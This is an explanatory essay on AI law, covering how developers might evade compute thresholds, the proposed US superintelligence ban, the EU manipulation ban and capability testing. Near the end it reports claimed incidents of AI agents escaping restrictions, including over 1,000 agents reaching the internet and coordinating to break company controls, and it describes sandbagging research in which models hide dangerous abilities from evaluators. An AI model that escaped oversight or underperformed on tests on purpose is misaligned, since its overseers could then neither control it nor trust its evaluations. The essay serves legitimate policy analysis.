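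High stakes favour a standard, because a careful review of one model might cost £1 million, a hundred times the figure in the example, and still cost far less than the harm it could prevent. But a court may rule too late to prevent that harm, so regulators would need to apply the standard before training or release, for instance through a licence. The developer would then also have an answer before it acted, as with advance clearance in tax.

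The recommendations concern safety duties, but vagueness is a more serious problem in a ban that carries criminal penalties. Developers' expertise is also a weaker reason to let them fill in the details when the law might forbid their main product.

The EU has since adopted a similar mixture for general-purpose models. The AI Act's compute threshold is a bright line, while the duty it triggers, to assess and reduce "systemic risks", is a standard. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes in detail how a developer can meet that standard. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines must show by other adequate means that it complies. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both remain bound by the Act. Officials can update the Code without amending the legislation, so the detailed guidance can change faster than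 the principles behind it.

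## How can a compute threshold be avoided, and which repairs hold?

A developer can stay below a compute threshold by splitting training into stages, training on an existing model's outputs (distillation), enlarging a smaller trained model, or using more compute when the model runs. A law can address splitting by counting the compute used across all stages of training. Lawmakers have not found a reliable way to count what a model gains from distillation or from extra compute at run time, so the EU also lets officials designate models below its threshold as subject to the same rules.

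### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Lawmakers want to identify dangerous models before release, and before training starts, developers already know roughly how much compute it will take. For many language models, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give training compute as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data needs about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Another two trillion tokens would take it over.

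Compute also correlates with capability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, presents data on 231 language models in which larger training runs generally produced models that predicted text better. Compute is known before release, unlike revenue and user numbers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that outsiders can verify compute after training, and that runs near the threshold are too expensive for most universities and small companies.

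The correlation between compute and performance is looser for individual tasks, such as giving advice on a weapon. Erben and colleagues consider compute an unreliable predictor for any single task, although a model seems to need a lot of pre-training before later techniques work well.

Developers also have some leeway in how they measure compute. They can apply the formula or calculate from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran. In 23 comparisons that Erben and colleagues cite, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The Commission accepts either method and allows a 30% margin of error around the developer's best estimate. Erben and colleagues would require both methods and use the geometric mean of the results, so that a developer could not pick the lower figure. If one method gave 8.5 × 10^24 and the other 1.2 × 10^25, the result would be 1.01 × 10^25,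 just over the 10^25 threshold.

### Fine-tuning

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways to make a model more capable with less of the training compute that counts toward a threshold: fine-tuning, model reuse, model expansion and inference compute. It compares the EU AI Act with Executive Order 14110, a US order that set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations and was revoked by President Trump in January 2025.

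Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and then fine-tunes it with 5 × 10^24. Each stage is below the 10^25 limit, but they total 1.1 × 10^25. The model crosses the limit only if the law counts the two stages together, and the executive order left that unclear.

Pistillo and Villalobos recommend counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether the developer does it all at once or in instalments. They derive this figure from a scaling law, a formula that relates compute to test loss (a model's error in predicting text it has not seen). Test loss varies by about 1% by chance, so they look for a fall of 2%. Under the scaling law, this takes 14.4% more compute, since 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144.

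In the example, fine-tuning uses 83% of the original compute, so it would count. But a developer that trained a model with 9.5 × 10^24 could add 1.3 × 10^24, or about 14%, without having to count it, which would bring the true total to 1.08 × 10^25.

Pistillo and Villalobos accept this gap because ordinary fine-tuning is cheap and very common. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, listed over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models, more than regulators could track.

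A bigger weakness is that test loss measures general performance, and fine-tuning can improve a particular skill with much less compute. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning that used about 2% of the original compute. The 15% rule would not cover an improvement in weapons knowledge that took equally little compute.

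Developers have also begun to use more compute for training after pre-training. Erben and colleagues estimate that one fine-tuning stage of Meta's Llama 3 used about 1% as much compute as its pre-training, whereas DeepSeek put about 20% of the budget for R1, its reasoning model, into training after pre-training. They still suggest letting developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together use less than 20% of total compute, unless officials ask for the figures, which would leave a larger gap than the 15% rule.

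### Distillation and other kinds of reuse

In distillation, a "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher" model. Kickstarting and reincarnation are similar methods for models that learn by trial and error. In both, a trained model guides a new one, which may eventually surpass it.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that these methods can reduce training compute by up to a factor of ten. With a tenfold reduction, a model that would have needed 2 × 10^25 FLOP would need 2 × 10^24, a fifth of the EU limit.

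Much of the paper's evidence for distillation is about model size rather than training compute. TinyBERT, for example, is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, but training a small model on enough data can still take a lot of compute. In the paper's direct comparison of distilled and ordinary models, the best distilled models match the others with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. Another of its examples used 50 times less compute than its teacher.

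The difference between a 2.5-fold and a tenfold saving matters for larger models. A model that would have needed 5 × 10^25 FLOP falls below the limit with a tenfold saving, at 5 × 10^24, but stays above it with a 2.5-fold saving, at 2 × 10^25. A model that would have needed 2 × 10^25 falls below the limit even with the smaller saving, at 8 × 10^24.

One of their proposed repairs is to lower the threshold tenfold for models that learn from others, to 10^24 in the EU. They thought this manageable because fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above that level by the end of 2024. But the right reduction depends on how much compute a model saves by learning from others, which is uncertain and varies between models. Legislators could cover many harmless models by lowering the threshold too far, or miss dangerous ones by not lowering it enough.

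Their other repair is to cover a student whenever its teacher exceeds the threshold, however little compute the student used. This does not require estimating the compute saved, and it would also cover a developer that trained a large teacher, kept it secret and sold only the student. In the EU, the secret teacher may already fall under the Act, because the Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work essential to a product or service. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope.

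The teacher rule is harder to apply when another developer owns the teacher model. Erben and colleagues point out that auditors struggle to tell whether a dataset contains AI-generated text, let alone which model produced it. Ordinary web pages now include such text, so a developer could use some without knowing it. A workable rule would therefore cover only deliberate or substantial use of a teacher's outputs.

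### Model expansion

In model expansion, a developer adds new parameters to a trained model and continues training. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch because part of it is already trained.

Pistillo and Villalobos put the compute saving from model expansion at 20% to 76%. With a 20% saving, a model that would have needed 2 × 10^25 FLOP would use 1.6 × 10^25 and stay over the limit, but with a 76% saving it would use 4.8 × 10^24 and fall below it. They suggest halving the threshold for expanded models, or lowering it to 2 × 10^24 in the EU to allow for the largest saving.

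These figures come from models far smaller than today's leading systems, so they are not a reliable guide to what a frontier developer would save. The 76% result is for DeiT-B, an image-recognition model, and the same method saved 39% and 60% on two language models.

Adding up the compute from every training run still prevents the crudest form of avoidance, in which a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, enlarges it and trains it with 6 × 10^24 more. The EU would count 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above its threshold of 10^25. The total would not be adjusted for the compute saved by enlarging an existing model, but the same is true of any other efficient training method.

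### Inference compute

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute on each request can replace about a 100-fold increase in training compute. Beyond that, adding inference compute stops improving most skills. In mathematics and coding, however, using 100,000 to a million times the normal inference compute can replace a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

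One proposed repair is to convert extra inference compute into its training equivalent and add it to the training count. If a developer trained a model with 10^24 FLOP and then used enough inference compute to match a hundredfold increase in training, the law would treat the model as having used 10^26. The proposal's illustration contains an arithmetic error: it describes an increase from 10^11 to 10^15 operations as thousandfold, when it is ten-thousandfold. The proposal also includes the caveat that the exchange rate differs between tasks.

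Pistillo and Villalobos doubt that many developers would find this route economical. Their figures allow a rough check. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses about 10^11 operations per token, and one trained with 10^26 uses about 10^12. If the smaller model needs 1,000 times its normal inference compute to keep up, it uses 10^14 per token. The developer saves about 10^26 operations in training but uses an extra 10^14 on every token, so the extra inference cancels the saving after about a trillion tokens, or a billion answers of 1,000 tokens each.

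A popular chatbot could produce that many answers within days, so relying on inference compute to avoid a threshold is expensive for a mass-market product. But the cost is small for rare, dangerous uses, such as getting a few hundred answers about a pathogen.

Inference compute is also difficult to regulate because it depends on how people use the model. A law could count the compute used at the highest setting a developer sells, but a customer who has downloaded the weights can run the model for as long as they like.

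The EU count excludes compute used to answer customers but includes much of the inference done during training, which greatly raises the total for some methods. Erben and colleagues calculate that AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to generate each move and only 10^11 to learn from it. A law that counted only the learning step would leave out more than 99% of that compute.

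The table shows the largest ordinary training run that a developer could match while staying below each limit, if the estimates held for frontier models.

| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Below 10^25 | Below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model expansion | 20% to 76% | 1.3 to 4.2 × 10^25 | 1.3 to 4.2 × 10^26 |
| Distillation, direct comparison | 60% | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| Distillation, "up to" estimate | 90% | 10^26 | 10^27 |
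| Extra inference, most skills | 99% | 10^27 | 10^28 |

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, associates leading models with about 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. On these estimates, distillation alone could not bring a model of that standard under the EU limit, but it might just bring one under the American limit.

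### What the EU, California and New York count

The EU AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training. Under the Commission's guidelines, which are not binding but set out how it will enforce the Act, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run. Anything the developer later does to the model, or pays someone else to do, counts as work on the same model. The developer in the fine-tuning example must therefore report 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and splitting the fine-tuning into ten small rounds would not change that total.

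The guidelines also prevent a developer from avoiding the threshold by assembling a large model out of small ones. If it combines ten models trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, it must count 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues had preferred to count only the largest component in some designs, though they admitted that developers might use this to hide compute.

The rules for distillation are more lenient. Developers must count the compute used to generate private training data, including discarded data, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Compute used to generate publicly accessible data does not count either. If a teacher took 10^26 FLOP to train and its student took 2 × 10^24, the student stays below the limit unless generating its data took another 8 × 10^24.

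A company that modifies another company's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.9 × 10^24. The total of 1.19 × 10^25 exceeds the Act's threshold of 10^25, but the second company has used slightly less than a third of the original compute, and the first is not responsible for the second's work. If the original model was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the second company could use more than 10^25 by itself without taking on those duties.

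The guidelines have no rule for adding up a modifier's successive changes. A company could make a change just under the one-third threshold, pause, and make another. The Commission could respond that the one-third figure is only indicative, since the actual test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or risk have changed significantly. A court might also treat a planned series of changes as one, as American judges do with the steps of a tax scheme. An express rule would be safer, and it could be as short as Pistillo and Villalobos's phrase "in one instance or in the aggregate".

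California's SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer applies to an earlier model. This supports adding up small changes, although a developer could argue that each was too minor to be "material". SB 53 also covers a company that starts from someone else's model more clearly than the EU guidelines do. It doesn't address distillation.

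New York at first covered distillation in the RAISE bill that legislators passed in 2025. The National Law Review explains that the bill applied to any model distilled from a frontier model if the student's compute cost more than $5 million. Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run at about $100 million, so the clause would have applied above roughly 5 × 10^24 FLOP. It would have covered a student that needed a tenth of that run's compute, but not one that needed a fiftieth.

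Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments aligned the definition of a frontier model with California's and removed the distillation clause. That clause was the only enacted provision that dealt with distillation by name. A student model now falls under the Act only if it passes the 10^26 threshold itself.

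| Rule | Later training by the same developer | Distillation from a larger model | Are small changes added together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Counts in full | Teacher's training does not count | Yes for the original developer, no rule for other companies |
| California, SB 53 | Counts if material | Not addressed | Probably |
| New York, RAISE as first passed | Not specified | Covered above $5 million | Not specified |
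| New York, RAISE as amended | Follows California | Clause removed | Probably, as in California |
| Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal | Counts above 15% | Covered if the teacher is over the limit, or under a lower threshold | Yes |

### Designating models below the line

In the EU, the Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 compute threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the AI Act's scientific panel. Because the Commission does not have to establish how the developer kept the compute down, designation is the only one of these repairs that works against all four techniques and any new ones.

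But officials have to find the model first. Under current rules, developers must notify the Commission when they cross a compute threshold, but good test results alone do not create this duty. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. This would help expose false reports and models that owe their performance to distillation.

Designation also takes effect late. A developer that crosses the threshold has extra duties from that moment, whereas one whose model the Commission designates has them only after learning of the decision. A developer can therefore delay these duties by staying below the threshold, even if the Commission eventually designates its model. The delay may be tolerable for a duty to test a model, but if the rule were a ban, the developer would already have built the forbidden system by the time the ban applied.

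Comparing models with the most advanced ones also causes a problem, because the standard rises as those improve. A model that can help someone make a weapon remains dangerous after competitors overtake it, but it may no longer qualify for designation. A red line would therefore need to refer to a fixed danger.

### Avoidance or ordinary efficiency?

No developer is publicly known to have kept a model below a compute threshold for legal reasons. In *Beyond FLOPs*, a critique of these thresholds, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn discuss this only as a hypothetical scenario. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that it has not happened, because developers often keep their training compute secret and there are too few of them to test statistically for clustering just below a threshold.

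The thresholds have clearly not kept the leading developers from exceeding them. At the end of 2024, about 20 models exceeded 10^25 and none was known to exceed 10^26, according to the data that Pistillo and Villalobos used. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) gives a second-hand count of more than 30 models above the EU threshold by May 2026. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, published that April, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to cross it within months. There is no reliable count for 10^26, but Sacks's figure puts the leading models well above it.

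Developers also have commercial reasons to use less compute. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn mention mixture of experts designs, which use only part of a model for each input, and Griffin, a Google DeepMind model that performed similarly to standard ones after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. Companies would want such savings even if no threshold existed. Distillation is just as ambiguous as a sign of avoidance, because a smaller model is also cheaper to run.

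A stronger sign of avoidance is a step that costs more than the direct route and makes sense only because of the threshold. For example, a developer might pay for a thousand times more inference on a mass-market product, or hire another company to finish a training run that the developer could have finished more cheaply itself.

Regulators do not need evidence of a developer's intent to decide whether a model is covered. A rule that counts every stage of training applies to honest and evasive developers alike, and designation depends on what the model can do. A court can consider intent when it sets the penalty.

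### Should lawmakers drop thresholds?

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn argue that compute doesn't measure data quality or training method, so a threshold will always cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill, in 2024, saying that smaller specialised models could be just as dangerous as larger ones. Sacks argues that a proposed American cutoff of 10^25 would burden smaller developers and favour richer ones.

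Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also fear that developers will stop training at the compute threshold and release models that are more biased and error-prone. A law could exempt training meant to make models safer, but Erben and colleagues advise against this because the same techniques often improve capabilities. A developer could also label almost any fine-tuning as safety work.

Yet these critics would not replace the number with a general judgement. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn think a qualitative test with many parts would create too much uncertainty, and they accept the need for bright lines. Erben and colleagues defend compute as the best measure available before release, as long as regulators use it to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny. Mistakes then do less harm, because officials can exempt a harmless model from the extra duties and designate a dangerous one that falls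 below the threshold.

People who want to keep the threshold disagree about whether to lower it because algorithms are improving or raise it because regulators have limited staff. Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26 for the EU, with reviews twice a year. France and Germany also pressed for a higher limit to spare local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission made a review one of its priorities for 2026, but *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) confirms that the limit was still 10^25 in October. Raising it would give officials fewer models to examine, but it would also make distillation a more effective way to hide one.

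Erben and colleagues also suggest setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. That would keep attention on the leading models as the industry grows, but it would be a poor boundary for a ban because the limit would rise whenever a developer carried out a larger run.

One US rule already uses a compute threshold to define a prohibition, though it restricts investment rather than development. Since January 2025, the US Treasury has barred Americans from certain transactions with Chinese AI companies when the system involved was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note that the limit falls to 10^24 for systems trained mainly on biological sequence data, and that some transactions require notification from 10^23. An investor who chooses a system just below 10^25 can therefore avoid the ban but may still have to report the deal. If an AI ban had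 a similar reporting requirement, regulators would learn which developers had stopped just below the threshold and could test their models.

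## What happens when a red line is defined by capability or purpose?

A red line defined by a dangerous ability applies to a model however its developer built it, so developers can't avoid it through distillation or extra inference compute. They can still dispute what counts as the ability and who measures it. The American superintelligence bill is broad enough to cover models already on sale, yet its main definition still leaves developers room to argue. The EU's bans on certain AI practices are hardest to design around where they depend on a system's effect rather than its technique.

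### How the American bill defines superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", and pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

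Stan reports that the bill defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers any system that outperforms humans in most cognitive domains or tasks, and the second covers any system that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The summary that Sanders and Casar published beforehand was wider, covering systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of domains and any system that "can easily be modified" to do so.

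The choice between "match" and "exceed" already matters. On 3 September, the day the sponsors announced their plan, OpenAI released its Astra model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term generally means AI that equals human reasoning. A model that only equalled human reasoning could fall under the summary's wording but outside a ban on systems that exceed it.

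The word "most" causes another problem, because somebody has to decide how to count domains. If a regulator divides mental work into ten domains and a model outperforms people in six, the ban applies. But if the developer then persuades a court to split one of the other four into six narrower domains, the model outperforms people in only six of 15, and the ban no longer applies even though the model's abilities are the same. The result also depends on whether the model has to beat an average adult or the best specialist in each domain.

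A developer could also divide the product into four models, each outperforming people in a different quarter of all domains, and sell them with a program that sends every question to the right one. Customers would have the use of a superintelligence, but the developer would argue that no single system met the definition. A court that looked at the substance could treat the package as one system, but a definition that expressly included connected models would be safer.

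The phrase "can easily be modified" addresses a different manoeuvre, in which a developer suppresses an ability before a sale and leaves customers to restore it. Fine-tuning can sometimes restore it cheaply. But "easily" could refer to money, time or skill, and a modification that is easy for a rival laboratory may be impossible for an ordinary customer. Legislators could remove the ambiguity by setting a maximum cost for the modification.

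### The precursor traits

The ban on precursors goes much further. Del Schlangen explains in a November 2026 article in the magazine Reason that the bill lists six traits and defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six, and using it only inside a company would count as deploying it. A developer that trained a model with less than 10^25 operations would be exempt from the pause but still subject to this ban.

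The table lists traits described in Reason and in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), and shows whether present systems have each trait and whether a developer could evade a red line based on it.

| Trait | Do present systems have it? | What a developer might argue |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Yes, by the sponsors' account | People still choose the questions, so the model only assists |
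| Hacking into computers | Yes, by the sponsors' account | The model can do it only with tools that a customer supplies |
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Disputed, and it depends on the weapon | The information was already in textbooks, so the model gave no real "uplift" |
| Deceiving humans | Yes, if writing a convincing lie on request counts | The false statement was a mistake, or part of a role the user asked for |
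| Modifying its own functions | Yes, if editing the software around the model counts | The model's weights did not change |

The sponsors also want the ban to cover systems that can subvert shutdown commands, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

Bans based on lists of traits have often failed when manufacturers could remove a trait without removing the danger. From 1994 to 2004, U.S. federal law banned certain semi-automatic rifles by name, and others if they accepted a detachable magazine and had at least two features from a list that included a bayonet mount and a flash suppressor. Manufacturers left off enough of the listed features to comply and sold rifles that fired the same way.

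The superintelligence bill is stricter because a model needs only one of the listed traits to fall under it, and most of those traits are dangerous in themselves. A developer that actually removed a model's ability to help design a pathogen would be complying with the law. A developer trying to avoid the law would more likely keep the ability and dispute how it is described, as in the table's last column.

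### Does the bill ban today's AI?

Schlangen's main objection in Reason is that the bill would outlaw models that leading laboratories are developing now. He relies on the sponsors' own press release, in which they attributed two of the listed abilities to today's models: hacking into computers and being able to "automate research to build smarter AI".

A developer could try to rely on the word "greatly". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Schlangen accepts that people could debate whether a doubling is "great", but points out that the bill also covers systems that "automate" research, without qualification.

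If, as he reads the bill, every leading model has a precursor trait, the permanent ban already forbids the systems that the temporary pause is supposed to cover, and the new department would have few advanced systems left to charter. Courts usually avoid interpretations that make part of a statute pointless, so a judge might read the traits narrowly, for example by requiring a model to automate research without any human direction. That would preserve the charter system, but it would also give developers a reason to keep one person nominally in charge of each project.

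Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, people are generally reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Developers often cannot predict exactly what a model will be able to do, so an engineer who went ahead with a training run knowing it might produce a listed trait could risk prosecution.

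A recklessness standard is useful because, if prosecutors had to prove intent, a developer could protect itself by not testing for forbidden abilities. But the standard is harsh when the forbidden traits are vague, because an engineer can hardly weigh the risk of crossing a line without knowing where it is. Clearer definitions would answer much of this objection without giving up the standard.

The sponsors argue that action is needed before anyone builds a superintelligence because developers are already losing control of weaker systems. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cites acknowledgements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had escaped control and hacked into other companies' systems. The office also describes an incident in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's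 restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the incident.

They add that the companies had promised to stop in such circumstances. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause scaling or delay new models if the technology outpaced its safeguards, and Meta and OpenAI later made similar commitments. Casar said that letting companies set limits according to their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry", Roll Call reports. A researcher on OpenAI's safety team and an engineer at Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

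The incidents are stronger evidence for acting early than for this particular list. They involved agents that broke out of their restrictions, but the ban on precursors would also cover a model that speeds up AI research under close supervision. Casar has since suggested a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly builds better AI. He cited S. 5493 as a model, but Schlangen found that the term appears only once in S. 5493 and is not defined there.

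Other critics object more to the ban's permanence than to its wording. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports an AI agency and sees a case for a temporary pause, possibly lasting years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. The bill would require the new department to pursue international agreements. Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

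### Banning an outcome

Campaigners sometimes describe the AI they want to ban by its result, such as "systems that could cause human extinction". This states the danger clearly but makes a poor legal test. If prosecutors have to show that a system caused a catastrophe, the law applies too late, and if they only have to show that it could cause one, the court has to choose between competing forecasts.

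The developer can also argue in its defence that someone else caused the disaster, such as a customer who misused the model, another company that connected it to a laboratory, or an official who ignored a warning. Laws on other serious dangers often avoid this problem by prohibiting an earlier step. Driving with too much alcohol in the blood is an offence even if the driver hits no one, and possessing nuclear material without permission can be a crime even if no one builds a bomb.

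Outcome language can still be useful in a campaign or in a law's purpose clause. A court could use the danger stated there to interpret a more precise prohibition, much as judges in tax cases have used evidence of what legislators wanted.

Anthropic has proposed a version of the outcome test that applies before harm occurs. In October 2026 the company confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill that would let a judge halt a frontier model. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that the judge could do so only if there was an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage.

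These numbers are less clear-cut than they look, because applying them requires a prediction. If a model has a 1% chance of enabling an attack that would kill 10,000 people, the expected number of deaths is 100, twice the figure in the draft, but there is a 99% chance that nobody dies. A judge would have to decide whether that is a threat to more than 50 people, and whether it is imminent when no attacker has yet appeared. The test suits an emergency order against a model already causing trouble. As a red line it would catch little, because a model can be very dangerous for months before any particular attack is imminent.

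### A treaty that counts operations instead

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, drafted a treaty that would limit training compute instead of defining superintelligence by its abilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. It would allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP only under monitoring. A coalition led by the United States and China would verify the limits, partly by tracking AI chips.

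A cap this low can keep developers below leading models even if they partly get around it. It is a tenth of the EU threshold and about a thousandth of the 10^27 FLOP that David Sacks associates with leading models. By Pistillo and Villalobos's most generous estimates, distillation could make a run of 10^24 FLOP equivalent to one ten times as large, and extra inference compute could make it equivalent to one a hundred times as large. A developer would need the full benefit of both to match a leading model. The separate cap on further training also blocks developers from starting with a large existing model instead.

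The treaty would prohibit many harmless models. Its drafters accept this because they think the danger is human extinction, and because they would let people keep using existing AI that is safe.

Better algorithms would still weaken any fixed compute threshold. If they have the effect of doubling training compute every nine months, a 10^24 FLOP run three years from now would be as effective as a 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP run today. To address this, the draft would let a technical body set up under the agreement revise the thresholds without countries having to renegotiate the treaty. It would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the limits harder to verify.

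The research ban brings back the problem of definition that the numerical limits were meant to avoid. A method for training medical models with less data might also help somebody train a superintelligence, and officials would have to judge whether the ban covers it. But the treaty depends less on that judgement than the American bill does, because if officials wrongly permit a piece of research, the cap still limits what anyone can build with it until the next revision.

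### The British bill

The UK Parliament received its own superintelligence bill in September 2026. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) presents the British and American bills as responses to the same fear, that increasingly powerful systems will escape human control. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the British proposals would allow fines or imprisonment and require the government to seek a global ban on developing, deploying and operating superintelligent AI.

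In the House of Commons, Alex Sobel, the MP behind the bill, described superintelligence as "capable of improving itself, replicating itself and resisting attempts to shut it down". These abilities are easier to test than general superiority to humans, since an evaluator can put a model in a sealed computer system and see whether it copies itself. But a definition that required all three would work badly, because a developer could avoid it by removing one ability and keeping the other two. Sobel also said that nobody knows how to keep such a system under human control. If a statute covered only systems that nobody knows how to control, developers would claim that they could control theirs.

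### An EU ban taken apart

The bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act are already law, and most describe a practice rather than a level of ability. The first prohibits AI that manipulates people. If a gambling app's AI learns which messages keep each user betting, a regulator must establish every condition in the table to show that it breaks this ban.

| Condition | What it depends on | How the app's developer might respond |
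|---|---|---|
| Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it | An act | Nothing, once the app is on sale |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Technique | Say that the messages are ordinary, truthful advertising |
| The objective or the effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Aim or effect | Show that users still understood the odds |
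| People take a decision they would not otherwise have taken | Effect | Argue that these users would have gambled anyway |
| The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | Effect or likelihood | Cap losses so that no user is badly hurt |

The regulator must prove all five, so the developer needs to defeat only one. The developer has the most room to redesign the technique. If officials object to false countdown timers, the developer can remove them and let the AI find a truthful message that works just as well. Officials and the developer would then have a new dispute over whether that message is "purposefully manipulative".

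The word "or" makes the other conditions harder to evade. A developer cannot defend itself just by denying that it meant to distort anyone's behaviour, because the effect is enough. The regulator can also act before a user loses his savings if such harm is reasonably likely. The Act's introductory recitals add that the developer need not have intended the harm, and that small harms can accumulate into a significant one.

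If a developer instead caps losses and the cap works, it has complied, because users no longer suffer the harm that the ban is meant to prevent. Conditions based on effect tend to encourage this kind of redesign, whereas a developer can meet a condition based on technique by changing the technique, even if users are no better off.

The fourth condition requires a comparison with what a person would otherwise have done, which is a familiar weakness in tax law. PepsiCo won its Australian tax case because the court could not identify a reasonable alternative to its contracts. An app with millions of users provides better evidence than a single contract, because the regulator could compare users who received the AI's messages with similar users who did not.

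Other bans in Article 5 are easier to avoid. The Act bans AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime "based solely" on profiling or personality traits. A developer can add one verifiable fact, such as a previous conviction, and argue that the prediction no longer rests solely on profiling. A court could reject that argument if the fact had no influence on the prediction, but it would need access to the model to find out. The Act also bans systems that infer emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. That ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so it does not apply to software that judges a worker's mood from typed messages.

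The 2026 amending law added a ban on AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban depends mainly on the output, so developers cannot avoid it by relabelling the software. A developer could still try to avoid making "realistic" images by offering only cartoon styles. Consent is harder to build into a product because the same image may be lawful or unlawful depending on what the person in it agreed to. A user ticking a box to declare that everyone consented would be very weak evidence that they did.

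### Who runs the test?

A developer can calculate training compute before a run starts, but a regulator learns what a model can do mainly by testing it, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. If a model completes a forbidden task in 1% of attempts, ten attempts will reveal the ability only about 10% of the time. With 300 attempts, the chance rises to about 95%. A developer that chose the number of attempts could therefore stay within the law by keeping that number low, without falsifying any results.

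Developers can also alter the model. In "AI Sandbagging" (2024), van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues prompted leading models to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping their scores on harmless ones. They also trained models to hide particular abilities until a user entered a password, so the models would look safe to an evaluator who did not know it. Volkswagen similarly fitted cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test.

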